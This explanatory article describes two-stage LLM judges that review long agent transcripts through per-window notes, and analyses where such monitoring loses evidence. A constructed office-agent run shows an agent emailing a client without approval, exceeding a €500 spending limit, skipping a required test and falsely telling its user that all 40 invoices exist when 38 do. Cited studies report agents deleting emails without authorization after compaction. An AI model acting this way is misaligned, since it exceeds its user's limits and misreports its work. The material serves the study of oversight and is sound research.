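# Two-Stage Judging of Long Transcripts: Window Judges and a Final Judge Who Reads Their Notes

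## What a two-stage judge is and why long transcripts lead to one

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates a piece of work, such as an answer to a question, an essay, or the record of another AI system's work on a task. Its verdict may be pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two candidates. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such evaluators, writes this as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $J$ is the judge, $x$ is the item, $C$ is any context the user supplies, such as the criteria, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Developers use these judges where human reviewers cost too much, and where no answer key exists for a program to check against.

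Often the item is the transcript of an agent, a language model that acts through tools. It might search the web, run code or change a database, then read the result and decide what to do next. The transcript records the user's messages, the model's messages and reasoning, each tool call and what the tool returned. Lengths vary widely. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) gave a judge 120 customer-service conversations in full, each about 2,500 to 26,000 characters long, or a few pages of text. *Classifier Context Rot*, by Martin and Roger, reports that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, so such a transcript is longer than two full-length novels.

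A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can process in one call, and the instructions, transcript and answer must all fit inside it. A single-pass judge reads the whole transcript and gives its verdict in one call. A two-stage judge reads each piece of the transcript in a separate call and takes notes, then gives its verdict in a final call based only on those notes.

### The procedure

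A program first cuts the transcript into contiguous windows $x_1, \dots, x_n$ (papers also call them chunks or segments). Splitting a transcript of $L$ tokens into windows of $C$ tokens gives $n = \lceil L/C \rceil$ windows, and $C$ must be well below the model's context window to leave room for the instructions and answer. The program usually cuts at a natural boundary, such as the end of a message. Neighboring windows may overlap slightly so that a passage at the edge keeps some of the surrounding text.

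A window judge then reads each window and writes a note on it:

$$m_i = f(x_i, Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the question for the judges, for instance whether the agent did anything its user had not authorized. The window judge $f$ is a model together with its instructions, and $m_i$ is its note on window $i$. A note can hold findings, quotations, a score, a confidence, or a mix of these. Many systems limit notes to a fixed set of fields, and a fact that fits none of them does not reach the final judge. No call to $f$ depends on the result of another, so all $n$ calls can run at the same time.

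The program collects the notes in the order of the transcript. If together they are too long for one call, a model merges them in groups into shorter notes, and repeats this until they fit. The final judge reads the notes and gives the overall verdict $v$:

$$v = g(m_1, \dots, m_n, Q)$$

For example, a 500,000-token transcript split into 50,000-token windows yields ten notes. If each note is 500 tokens long, the final judge reads 5,000 tokens, or one percent of the original.

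The two formulas show where information can be lost. The final judge $g$ does not receive the transcript, so it cannot tell apart two transcripts that produce the same notes, and it cannot check whether a note is overstated. The window judge $f$ receives only one window. A cross-window fact is one that follows only from material in two or more windows, and it reaches the final judge only if each window judge involved records its own part without seeing the others.

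Combining facts from separate windows is sometimes easy. In an example from *Map reduce*, a documentation page for the programming library LangChain, one document contains the fact that Harrison went to Harvard and another contains the fact that Harrison obtained his degree in 2020. The question is where and when Harrison obtained the degree, and the combined answer is correct. But this question mentions both place and time, so each fact is clearly relevant on its own. A question such as whether an agent exceeded its authority gives a window judge much less indication of what to record.

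The value of a two-stage verdict therefore depends on which facts spanning several windows never reach the final judge, and on how the final judge handles notes that conflict or claim too much. In experiments on splitting long inputs, a third source of loss is the model's confusion, which grows with the length of the text it reads.

### Origins in book summarization

Two-stage judging comes from work on summarizing books. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used GPT-3 models that took 2,048 tokens at a time, while the books in their training set averaged more than 100,000 words. They trained a model to summarize small sections, then to summarize the joined summaries, repeating until one summary remained. Each step aimed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. They also described losses that now concern designers of judges. An early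 detail in a mystery novel may matter only later, and a growing resentment may show in many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her "hand" for a dance, but the model, which was given only the local passage, reported a proposal of marriage. Chase (2022), in *Harrison/base combine doc chain (#264)*, a December 2022 change to the LangChain library, documented the general pattern as "map reduce": run one prompt on every piece (map), then another that combines the outputs (reduce). The documentation listed some loss of information in the combining call as a drawback. A year later, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BOOOOKSCORE*, tested this kind of merging against a running summary on 100 newly published books. A two-stage judge keeps the same structure but produces findings and a verdict instead of summaries.

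### Too long to fit, and too long to judge well

Some transcripts do not fit in a model's context window, even though windows have grown more than 500-fold since GPT-3, to over a million tokens in 2026 by the count in Plannotator's *what is context rot*. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, whose judge receives each run in one request. Runs can last hundreds of steps, and Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the context window. Smaller judges reach their limits much earlier. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), two compact decision models with 32,000-token windows had an overall accuracy of only about 46% on long-context items, because they rejected most of the longest ones. They were right on 73.8% and 70.4% of the items they answered. Researchers have also had to leave agent traces out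 of evaluations on the TRAIL benchmark because of their length.

A transcript that fits in a judge's context window may still be too long to judge well. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave evaluators pairs of agent transcripts for the same task and asked which was better. Accuracy fell sharply on long transcripts for all three kinds of evaluator they tested: models that output only a score, models trained to write out a comparison, and general-purpose judges. Martin and Roger found a similar problem in safety monitoring, where frontier models miss dangerous actions more often as transcripts get longer. Other researchers call this kind of decline context rot. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) describes it in search agents, which give uncertain answers too early.

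But the decline varies by model and dataset. In the same long-context test in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, where guessing would be right half the time, a small judge called Kev-4B scored 78% on items of 4,000 tokens and about 20 points lower at 8,000. At 64,000 tokens it scored 44%, though on only nine items. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at every length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted judged texts by length across six datasets and found that judges were not consistently worse on longer texts. On one dataset of writing preferences, some models did better on the longer texts.

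These results support splitting when the judge is a small model, or when a transcript runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens and only a few of them matter. They only weakly support splitting a transcript of 30,000 tokens that a frontier model can read whole. Splitting makes it easier to miss facts that span windows, and it may bring little benefit at that length.

### Other ways to handle a long transcript

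The simplest alternative is the single pass, which Chase called "stuffing". It needs one call and lets the judge see all the evidence together. *OSWorld-Pro* settled on it after trying many judge designs, even though its judge has to track tens of subgoals.

Another option is to cut out the middle. Im did this when testing customer-service agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark with airline and retail tasks. When a conversation passed 12,000 characters, Im's standard judge received only the beginning and end, and never more than 600 characters of any tool result. Of 120 conversations that people had labeled, 57 were over the limit. Judging all 120 again in full changed agreement with the human labels by at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The judge still passed 10 of the 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, so something other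 than the cut caused those failures.

That result is reassuring only for transcripts of this size. The longest was little more than twice the limit, but applying the same rule to 500,000 tokens would discard more than 99% of the text, regardless of what it contained. Shortened evidence appeared to do harm elsewhere in the same experiment. Im had added automatic checks, or gates, that used a digest of the conversation to review each database change before it was made. In the episodes Im traced, the digest left out the order status and the customer's authentication, and the gates rejected valid requests.

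To write a running summary, a model reads the windows in order and updates a single text, $s_i = u(s_{i-1}, x_i, Q)$, where $u$ is the model call that makes the update. The model reads each window with some knowledge of what came before, which a window judge lacks, but the calls cannot run in parallel and any later revision can drop an early detail. Chang and colleagues found a trade-off between the two methods when summarizing books. Their annotators marked 840 passages as confusing in GPT-4's running summaries and 353 in its merged ones, yet they preferred the running summaries for level of detail in 83% of comparisons. With windows of 2,048 tokens, 91% of the sentences in Claude 2's merged summaries had no coherence error, compared with 79% in its running summaries; with windows of 88,000 tokens, the two methods were level. These scores measure coherence, not accuracy. Missing details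 harm a judge's work more than clumsy prose does, so the advantage of merging may carry over only in part.

A fixed rule can also replace the final judge. It combines the window judges' scores, for example by taking the highest one or by flagging the transcript if any window passes a threshold. Whatever combines the window results, whether a rule or a model, is called the reducer. Taking the highest score suits questions that a single bad act is enough to decide. Wang and colleagues follow the same logic in labeling whether agents properly refused harmful requests, where the worst unsafe episode determines the label for the whole transcript. A fixed rule takes little compute, and anyone can check how it reached its result, but it cannot connect a permission in one window with an action in another or discount a high score that rests on a misreading.

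Designers can also give the last stage some of the source text instead of notes alone. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, observe that repeated merging can amplify a model's fabrications. They passed selected source passages upward, either beside the summaries or in their place, and with Llama 3.1 models this worked better than merging summaries alone. Similarly, a window judge can include verbatim quotations in its notes. The final judge can then compare a claim with its evidence, but only with the evidence that the window judge chose to quote.

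### A final judge is not a meta-judge

Final judges are easy to confuse with "meta-judges", because both read what other judges wrote. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a meta-judge as a judge of judges. It typically receives the original prompt, the model's answer and another judge's evaluation of that answer, and it decides whether the evaluation is sound. A final judge evaluates the transcript, which it knows only through the window judges' notes.

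One arrangement in their survey, named "Conclude", resembles a two-stage judge because a meta-judge combines several judgments into a single decision of its own. But those judgments all concern the same complete item, so if two of them disagree about whether an answer is correct, at least one is mistaken. Window notes concern different parts of a transcript. A note that the user gave no permission and a note that the user did may both be accurate, each for its own window. A final judge that treats them as rival opinions, and picks the more confident one or sides with the majority, will discard a true statement. It should instead work out which came first and what the agent did in between, which is possible only if the notes recorded the order of events.

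## A worked transcript: the rule in one window and the breach in another

The following run is a constructed example. An office agent prepares the quarter's invoices for the owner of a small firm. It can send email, read and write files, update a ledger and pay for small services. The transcript is 120,000 tokens long, and a program cuts it into six windows of 20,000 tokens. Each window judge receives only its own window and is asked whether the agent broke any of the user's instructions. It answers with a verdict and a sentence of explanation.

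| Window | What happens | Window judge's note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user sets the task and three rules: email no client without my approval, spend at most €500 in all, and test the invoice script on March's invoices before using it. The agent agrees and opens the client folder. | No violation. The user explained the task and the agent confirmed the instructions. |
| 2 | The agent asks to email client A about a missing order number. The user approves that one email, and the agent sends it. The user uploads a price list, rates_v2. The agent pays €190 for a company search. | No violation. The agent asked for approval before emailing a client. |
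| 3 | The user uploads another list, rates_v3. The agent writes the invoice script and runs it for the quarter. It enters client A's invoice in the ledger as €4,100, though the timesheet gives €1,400. It tells the user that all 40 invoices are in the shared folder. | No violation. The agent wrote a script and produced the invoices. |
| 4 | A listing of the shared folder shows 38 invoices. The user asks for prices from "the earlier file". The agent opens rates_v3 and reruns the script. It pays €180 for address checks. | No violation. The agent updated the prices as the user asked. |
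| 5 | The agent emails client B its invoice. | No violation. The agent sent a client its invoice with a polite message. |
| 6 | The user tells the agent that it may now email client B. The agent replies that the invoice has gone out. It corrects client A's ledger entry to €1,400 and pays €210 for a courier. | No violation. The agent corrected a ledger entry and finished the task. |

The final judge reads the six notes and passes the run, reasoning that no window contains a violation and that the agent asked before it emailed a client. The verdict is wrong because the agent emailed client B when the user had approved only one email, to client A.

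Each window judge read its own window correctly. Window 1 contains the rule but no email, and nothing in window 5 forbids sending a customer an invoice, which is ordinary office work. The note on window 2 makes this worse by giving the final judge a reason to believe that the agent followed the rule throughout.

### Seven facts that no single window shows

*SPD-RAG* (2026) reports that LLM×MapReduce, a method for splitting long documents, distinguishes two difficulties: one chunk may depend on context from another, and two chunks may contradict each other. A finer division is useful for transcripts, because a change to the notes may fix one loss but not another. The office run contains seven cross-window facts, and the verdict notes lose all of them.

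The breach consists of the rule in window 1, the email in window 5, and the lack of any approval for client B in between. A judge who knows only the rule and the email cannot tell whether an exception was made.

The agent claims in window 3 that all 40 invoices are in the folder, but the listing in window 4 shows 38. Neither the claim nor the listing is unusual on its own.

The agent makes payments of €190, €180 and €210. Each is below the €500 limit, but together they exceed it, at €580. The final judge can catch this only if the window judges' notes record the amounts rather than opinions about them. Similarly, finding the second-smallest number in a long list requires the two smallest numbers from every window.

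The agent never tests the script. No passage shows this, so a window judge has nothing to quote. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at detecting omitted text even with all the material in front of them, and that fewer omissions make the task harder. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in judges of clinical notes. It tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes about the same consultation, identical except for a single error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, where chance is 50%. Splitting the transcript adds a further problem, because the evidence that no test took place is the absence of one from all six windows. A system that discards windows marked "NO INFORMATION", as LLM×MapReduce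 does, discards that evidence.

"The earlier file" in window 4 means rates_v2, from window 2. The judge of window 4 sees the phrase and the agent opening a price list, but cannot tell that it is the wrong list.

The order of events matters because the user approves an email to client B only in window 6, after the agent has already sent it. A final judge who learns only that the user approved emails to A and B, and that the agent emailed both, will not see a breach.

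With the wrong ledger entry in window 3, the danger is instead an unfair fail. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) treats errors as local. It judges each step on the evidence the agent had at the time, and a run with a wrong step may still succeed if a later step offsets the error. A window judge can tell whether the ledger entry was wrong, but only a judge who knows about window 6 can tell whether it was later offset.

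### Why the final judge cannot make up the loss

Write $M(T)$ for the list of notes on a transcript $T$:

$$M(T) = (f(x_1,Q), \dots, f(x_n,Q))$$

Suppose two transcripts $T$ and $T'$ yield the same notes, but the right verdict is fail for $T$ and pass for $T'$. The final judge receives the same input both times. If it is deterministic, it returns the same verdict for both, so one verdict is wrong. If it samples its answer, let $p$ be the probability that it returns fail given these notes. It is then wrong about $T$ with probability $1-p$ and about $T'$ with probability $p$. These add up to 1, so its error probability is at least 1/2 on at least one of the transcripts. Using a stronger model or longer reasoning for the final judge doesn't avoid this, because the proof makes no assumption about how that judge works.

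The office run has such a partner on the question of whether the emails were authorized. It is the same transcript except that in window 1 the user lets the agent email clients freely. All six window notes can stay the same, word for word.

A judge given notes like these should say that they do not settle the matter, but models differ greatly in whether they do so. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built pairs of agent runs in which a fault begins at different steps but the log given to the model is byte-for-byte identical. They told the models to report insufficient evidence in such cases. On detailed logs, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4%, GPT-5.5 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max 100%. On equally ambiguous sparse logs, none of the five named a single origin. Telling the models to rule out rival explanations before naming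 an origin reduced the three lower rates to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9%, but did not change the two at 100%. The runs were synthetic, and the models were asked where a fault began, not whether the agent broke a rule. Still, the difference between detailed and sparse logs suggests that detailed notes without the deciding fact may be more dangerous than obviously sparse ones.

To rule out the problem, the judge of window 1 would need a different note for every set of clients the rule could cover, which takes at least $N$ bits for a firm with $N$ clients. Suppose window 1 may forbid emails to any subset $S$ of the clients, and window 5 contains one email, to client $i$. The agent breaks the rule exactly when $i$ is in $S$, but the judge of window 1 writes its note without seeing $i$. If it writes the same note for two different subsets, some client belongs to only one of them. When window 5 contains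 an email to that client, all six notes are the same in both cases, but the email is a breach in only one, so the final judge errs in one of them.

An error-free judge of window 1 therefore needs a different note for each of the $2^N$ subsets. Only $2^N - 1$ strings are shorter than $N$ bits (a bit is one yes-or-no digit), so at least one note must be at least $N$ bits long. A fixed "no violation" note contains no information about which subset is present.

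This is a standard result in communication complexity, the study of how much separate parties must tell each other to compute something together. Roughgarden covers it in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015). Alice holds a string of $n$ bits, Bob holds a position $i$, and Alice must send one message from which Bob can work out the $i$-th bit. If Bob instead holds a set, as when window 5 contains several emails, the task becomes set disjointness, which means deciding whether any emailed client is forbidden. Roughgarden proves that every deterministic one-way protocol for disjointness needs at least $n$ bits in the worst case.

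Tolerating some error does not help much. For random inputs to the single-bit problem, with $n$ of 300 or more, Bob is wrong at least one time in eight if the message is $n/10$ bits long. Bob also has an advantage over the final judge, because he sees his own input in full and the final judge has only a note on window 5. The bound also covers a running summary, because Roughgarden shows that any reader who goes through a text once with $s$ bits of memory gives Alice and Bob a protocol with an $s$-bit message.

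*Simultaneous Multiparty Communication Complexity of Composed Functions* (2017) describes a model closer in form to the two-stage judge. Players who cannot talk to each other each send a message to a referee, who does not know their inputs and cannot reply. This never takes fewer bits than letting the players converse, and it can take far more. If the judge of window 5 could send the recipient's name back to the judge of window 1, about $\log_2 N$ bits would be enough for $N$ clients, or ten bits for 1,000. This is a good argument for letting a final judge question the window judges.

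The bound by itself is a minor concern. For 1,000 clients it is 125 bytes, and real users seldom forbid an arbitrary subset; "no client" covers everyone in two words. The difficulty is that the judge of window 1 has no indication that recipients will matter, as opposed to prices, file names, dates or promises. In practice, $N$ counts every fact in the window that might affect a later verdict.

A result from document reading is consistent with this but does not prove it. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) split documents of 100 pages or more into chunks, had a model answer each question from every chunk, and then combined the answers. This scored 0.193, while a single request scored 0.204. According to the paper, the combining step cannot recover evidence that is missing from all the chunk answers. But since the single request did only slightly better, document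 length must account for much of the difficulty.

### Notes that record facts instead of verdicts

If different transcripts produce the same note, the note format should change so that they produce different ones. Each window judge could leave the verdict to the final judge and fill in three fields: the rules and permissions in force, what the agent did, and any questions the judge can't answer from its window. For the office run, a window judge might write the following.

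| Window | Standing rules | Actions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email no client without approval. Spend at most €500 in all. Test the script on March's invoices before using it. | Opened the client folder. | Does the agent run the test? |
| 2 | User approved one email, to client A, about an order number. | Emailed client A after the approval. Received rates_v2. Paid €190. | None. |
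| 3 | None. | Received rates_v3. Wrote and ran the invoice script. Entered client A's invoice as €4,100; timesheet gives €1,400. Told the user that all 40 invoices were in the folder. | Which amount is right? |
| 4 | Take prices from "the earlier file". | Opened rates_v3. Reran the script. Paid €180. | Which file did the user mean? |
| 5 | None. | Emailed client B its invoice. | None. |
| 6 | User approved an email to client B. | Told the user that the invoice had gone out. Corrected client A's entry to €1,400. Paid €210. | None. |

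The final judge can now find the breach. It can also add up the payments, see that the approval for client B came after the email, work out that "the earlier file" was rates_v2, and match the ledger error with its correction. The judge of window 5 only had to list its email, without deciding whether it mattered.

The notes still leave two gaps. The listing of 38 invoices is tool output, which fits none of the three fields, so the final judge has nothing to check the false claim of 40 against. No note mentions a test either, and the final judge cannot tell whether the agent never ran one or a window judge did not think it worth listing.

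The new notes total 136 words, compared with 71 for the verdicts. The gap would be larger with real transcripts, because the invented windows contain only a handful of actions each. If a real window held 50 tool calls and the judge wrote ten words about each, six notes would come to 3,000 words, while the verdicts would stay just as short. Asking only for actions that affect money, other people or stored data would remove most of that length, but it would require deciding beforehand what can matter.

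The notes above also assume that window judges copy rules faithfully, which research on compaction gives some reason to doubt. In compaction, an agent near its context limit replaces its history with a summary and continues from it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted standing rules in long histories and found, in *Lost in Context Compaction*, that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. In one experiment, they asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the rule.

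*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied real coding sessions and found much better retention overall, at 81%. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. "Email no client without approval" is the kind of rule that summaries tend to drop. This may be because summaries are written to help an agent continue its task, and restrictions do little to help with that.

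A window judge whose note has a field for rules has an easier task and reads a shorter text. On one of the datasets that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long instead of 100,000. So the low figures probably overstate the risk for a well-designed note.

A note can also record a permission without its limits. If the note on window 2 read "user approved emailing clients", the final judge would pass the run again, and this time it could cite a permission. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests for this fault in the stored memories of AI systems, where a suggestion or an uncertain report can turn into a standing rule once the condition that limited it is lost. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the fault appeared in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, and storing a label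 of authority with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. The equivalent for notes is to record who gave a permission, what it covers, and how many times the agent may use it.

### Giving every window judge the instructions

Another remedy is to put the user's opening instructions into every window judge's prompt. Five extra copies of a 300-token instruction add only 1,500 tokens to a 120,000-token transcript. The judge of window 5 would then know that client emails need approval, and would see no approval.

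The judge of window 3 would have raised the same alarm if the agent had emailed client A there, even though window 2 contains the approval for that email. The instructions state the rule but not the exceptions, so a window judge should write "no approval in this window" rather than "violation", and another note has to record the approval.

The instructions help the judges detect things the agent never did. Each window judge can answer directly whether the agent tested the script in its window. Six answers of "no" are evidence that the test never happened, whereas six notes that don't mention a test could mean the judges didn't check for one. Fox and colleagues used a similar method to recover some of the missed omissions in clinical notes. They had a model list the facts in the consultation, then check the note for each fact separately. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and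 2.7% of the clean ones. A version that did everything in one call flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions, though their task of finding any missing fact is harder than checking for one named test.

| Cross-window fact | Verdict notes plus instructions | Fact notes | Fact notes plus instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and breach | Found, with false alarms | Found | Found |
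| Claim of 40, listing of 38 | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Payments above the limit in total | Lost | Found | Found |
| Test never run | Found if each judge must answer | Uncertain | Found if each judge must answer |
| "The earlier file" | Lost | Found | Found |
| Approval after the email | Lost | Found | Found |
| Ledger error repaired later | Lost | Found | Found |

These outcomes depend on how the example was constructed and on every window judge filling in its fields correctly. None of the three changes catches the conflict between 40 and 38. A fourth field, for claims made to the user and the relevant tool results, would catch it but would lengthen the notes again.

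Users also set rules after the opening message, as in windows 2, 4 and 6. In the compaction study, Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of rules. The list retained 90% to 95% of the rules, and building it took at most 13 seconds for 100,000 tokens. Giving every window judge such a list would cover the later permissions too, as long as each entry shows its place in the transcript. Otherwise, the list would show the judge of window 5 an approval for client B but not that it came too late.

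A designer can also give each window judge a running summary of the earlier windows, as *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) does when scoring agent runs. The judge of window 5 would then have the rule from window 1, provided every update to the summary kept it. Salle and colleagues tested agents on programming tasks with three rules against cheating, and found that an agent's summary lacked about one rule after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* treats one earlier judge with a memory as a cautionary case, because experiments that removed the memory suggested that it helped little and could spread errors.

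### Recall that is not detection

A designer might test whether a set of notes carries the facts it should by planting faults in transcripts and measuring recall, the share of those faults that the final judge flags. Recall can be badly misleading, and Mohammadi (2026) showed how in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated support desk.

The desk handles refund requests. An agent has seven tools, including an order lookup, an eligibility check and a refund command, and a written procedure to follow. The software does not enforce the procedure. Like a real payment system, it will pay a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility, so a run can break the rules and still end in the correct refund. A fixed script produces runs that follow the procedure exactly. A second program makes one edit to such a run and replays it, so the simulation generates every tool result in the faulty version.

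Mohammadi used six kinds of fault, with 50 runs of each:

- looking up the order a second time instead of the refund policy
- requesting the policy for a product that does not exist
- refunding without the eligibility check
- refunding an amount that the check did not authorize
- stopping before the task is done
- adding an invented promise to the reply

With 100 clean runs, this makes 400 labeled trajectories. The labels are exact and needed no human annotators. The program made each faulty run from a correct run, its clean parent.

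The first four kinds of fault leave the final reply to the customer unchanged. Mohammadi showed Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters, only the request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged their clean parents just as often because the input was identical. The rate depended on the type of request. The model flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, and none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent rightly passed an expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed order to a human.

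Paired discrimination removes this effect. Let $\hat{y}$ be 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it does not, let $F$ be the set of faulty runs, and let $\tau_0$ be the clean parent of $\tau$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{\tau \in F}\left[\hat{y}(\tau) - \hat{y}(\tau_0)\right]$$

A perfect judge has a $\Delta$ of +1, while a judge that flags everything has a $\Delta$ of zero despite its 100% recall. One of Mohammadi's judges, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories, for a recall of 99% and a $\Delta$ of −0.012. The judge that saw only replies had a $\Delta$ of zero on all four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged.

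Separating serious faults from harmless ones did not make recall trustworthy. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that did not. After pairing, these figures became +0.393 and +0.048, and both came entirely from the two kinds of fault that change the reply.

When the same 14-billion-parameter model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. It was much weaker on invented promises. Of the four sentences containing them, it caught one, about a voucher, 8 times out of 8, and the other three once in 42. A majority vote over three samples tripled the compute but didn't measurably improve results, since the samples mostly missed the same faults.

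Mohammadi then varied the evidence and the instructions separately. On faults that leave the reply unchanged, a judge that saw all the steps scored +0.69 when told to assess only the reply and +1.00 when told to check each step. Without the steps, the judge could not detect these faults under either instruction. The reruns used a newer version of the software that serves the model, and recall on these faults for the judge that saw only the reply fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Its $\Delta$ stayed at zero, so a designer who tracked only recall would have seen a large change even though the judge could not detect these faults with either version.

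These results come from one simulated desk, two small models and faults that a program planted one at a time. Real agents fail in other ways. When the 14-billion-parameter model ran the desk for 60 episodes, a rule checker found faults in 13, all of them early stops, and the step-checking judge flagged only six. The magnitudes should not carry over to other settings, but the zero for identical inputs does, because it follows from the same argument as the limit on final judges.

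### Pairing transcripts to test the notes

A final judge whose notes omit a fact is like Mohammadi's reply-only judge, except that it reads the notes instead of the reply. The same comparison can therefore test whether the notes convey a given fact.

The test starts from a clean version of the office run, in which the agent breaks no rule and the user approves emails to clients A and B in window 2. A faulty twin changes only window 2, narrowing the approval to client A, which makes the email in window 5 a breach. The judge of window 2 reads both versions, the other five notes stay fixed, and the final judge reads each set of notes. If the notes on window 2 are the same for both versions, $\Delta$ is zero in expectation, however many faulty runs the final judge flags. Testing other facts requires other twins, in which payments add up to €480 or €580, a script test is present or absent, or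 an approval comes before or after the email.

Two further measurements are needed to show which stage lost the fact when $\Delta$ is low. First, a single-pass judge reads the same pairs in full, to show how well the model does with all the evidence. Second, a person adds the missing fact to the note before the final judge reads it. If $\Delta$ then rises to the single-pass level, the window judge dropped the fact. If it stays low, the final judge had the fact but didn't use it.

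Making the twins takes care because the same fact often appears in several places in a transcript. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In the office run, if the email rule were deleted from window 1, a window judge could still infer it from the agent's request for approval in window 2. Narrowing the approval avoids this problem. Window judges also word their notes differently from one run to the next, so each pair needs several runs. A few dozen pairs would be enough to detect a fact that the notes almost always lose, but too few to measure rare false alarms. Even Mohammadi's 100 clean runs with no flags are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

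## Experiments on when splitting a long input helps

The office run shows what splitting can lose, but a model that reads 20,000 tokens at a time also has less text to confuse it than one that reads 120,000. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares this benefit with the loss. Its system is structured like a two-stage judge, with readers in place of the window judges and an aggregator in place of the final judge. All windows are about the same length.

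### Three sources of loss

Let $S$ be the score of an answer, above 0 and at most 1, such as accuracy averaged over many inputs. Let $y^*$ be the right answer, $a^*$ the best notes that the note format allows, and $\hat a$ the notes that the readers actually write. Let $h^*$ be the best possible aggregator and $h$ the real one. The share of the ideal score that the system keeps is

$$\frac{S(h(\hat a))}{S(y^*)} = \frac{S(h^*(a^*))}{S(y^*)} \times \frac{S(h(a^*))}{S(h^*(a^*))} \times \frac{S(h(\hat a))}{S(h(a^*))}$$

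The first ratio measures task loss, which arises because even perfect notes may lack a fact the answer needs, as with the verdict notes on the office run. The second measures aggregator loss, how much worse the real aggregator does than the best one when both receive perfect notes. The third measures model loss, the damage from readers' mistakes.

The equation needs no assumption about the models, because the scores in the middle cancel. If $\mathcal{L} = -\ln \rho$ is the loss for a ratio $\rho$, the product becomes a sum:

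$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{system}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aggregator}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$$

Suppose the ideal score is 1, the best aggregator with perfect notes scores 0.90, the real aggregator with perfect notes scores 0.855, and the real system scores 0.684. The ratios between successive scores are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80. The losses, which are the negative natural logs of these ratios, are 0.105, 0.051 and 0.223, and their total before rounding is 0.380. The readers cause more than half of this loss. If the other ratios stayed the same, a perfect aggregator would raise the score only to 0.72, while perfect readers would raise it to 0.855.

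Nobody has the perfect notes or the best aggregator, so Xu and colleagues could not measure the ratios directly. They inferred which loss dominates from how scores changed with window length. The designer of a judge can estimate the ratios more closely with hand-corrected notes, as in the test with paired transcripts. Task loss depends on the note format as much as on the question. It is large for verdict notes on the office run and smaller for notes that list facts.

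### Why splitting should win at some length

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue against splitting. Notes are computed from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the right answer than the text does. A perfect single reader therefore does at least as well as any system that works from notes. Splitting can win only if the actual single reader uses its text badly.

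Xu and colleagues give conditions under which splitting a long enough input must produce a lower loss than using a single reader. Let $\mathcal{L}_1(T)$ be the single reader's loss on an input of $T$ tokens. They assume that $\mathcal{L}_1(T)/T$ grows without limit, so the loss grows faster than linearly, and that splitting adds a loss of at most $b$ per window of $C$ tokens, including any loss from combining the notes. The split system's loss is then at most about $bT/C$. Since $\mathcal{L}_1(T)/T$ eventually exceeds $b/C$, there is a length $T_0$ beyond which splitting always has the lower loss, even when the split system uses a weaker model.

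The first assumption is strong, because it requires the single reader's score to fall faster than any exponential. Some of the data fit it. On a task such as finding the second-smallest number in a long list, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time at 1,000 tokens, 54% at 64,000 and 33% at 128,000. Its loss, measured as the negative log of accuracy, was 0.22 higher at 64,000 tokens than at 1,000 and 0.71 higher at 128,000, so doubling the length more than tripled the increase. But GPT-4o made no errors at any length when it only had to look up a value in a list of pairs. The last doubling also took it to the limit of its context window, where a sharp drop may have other causes.

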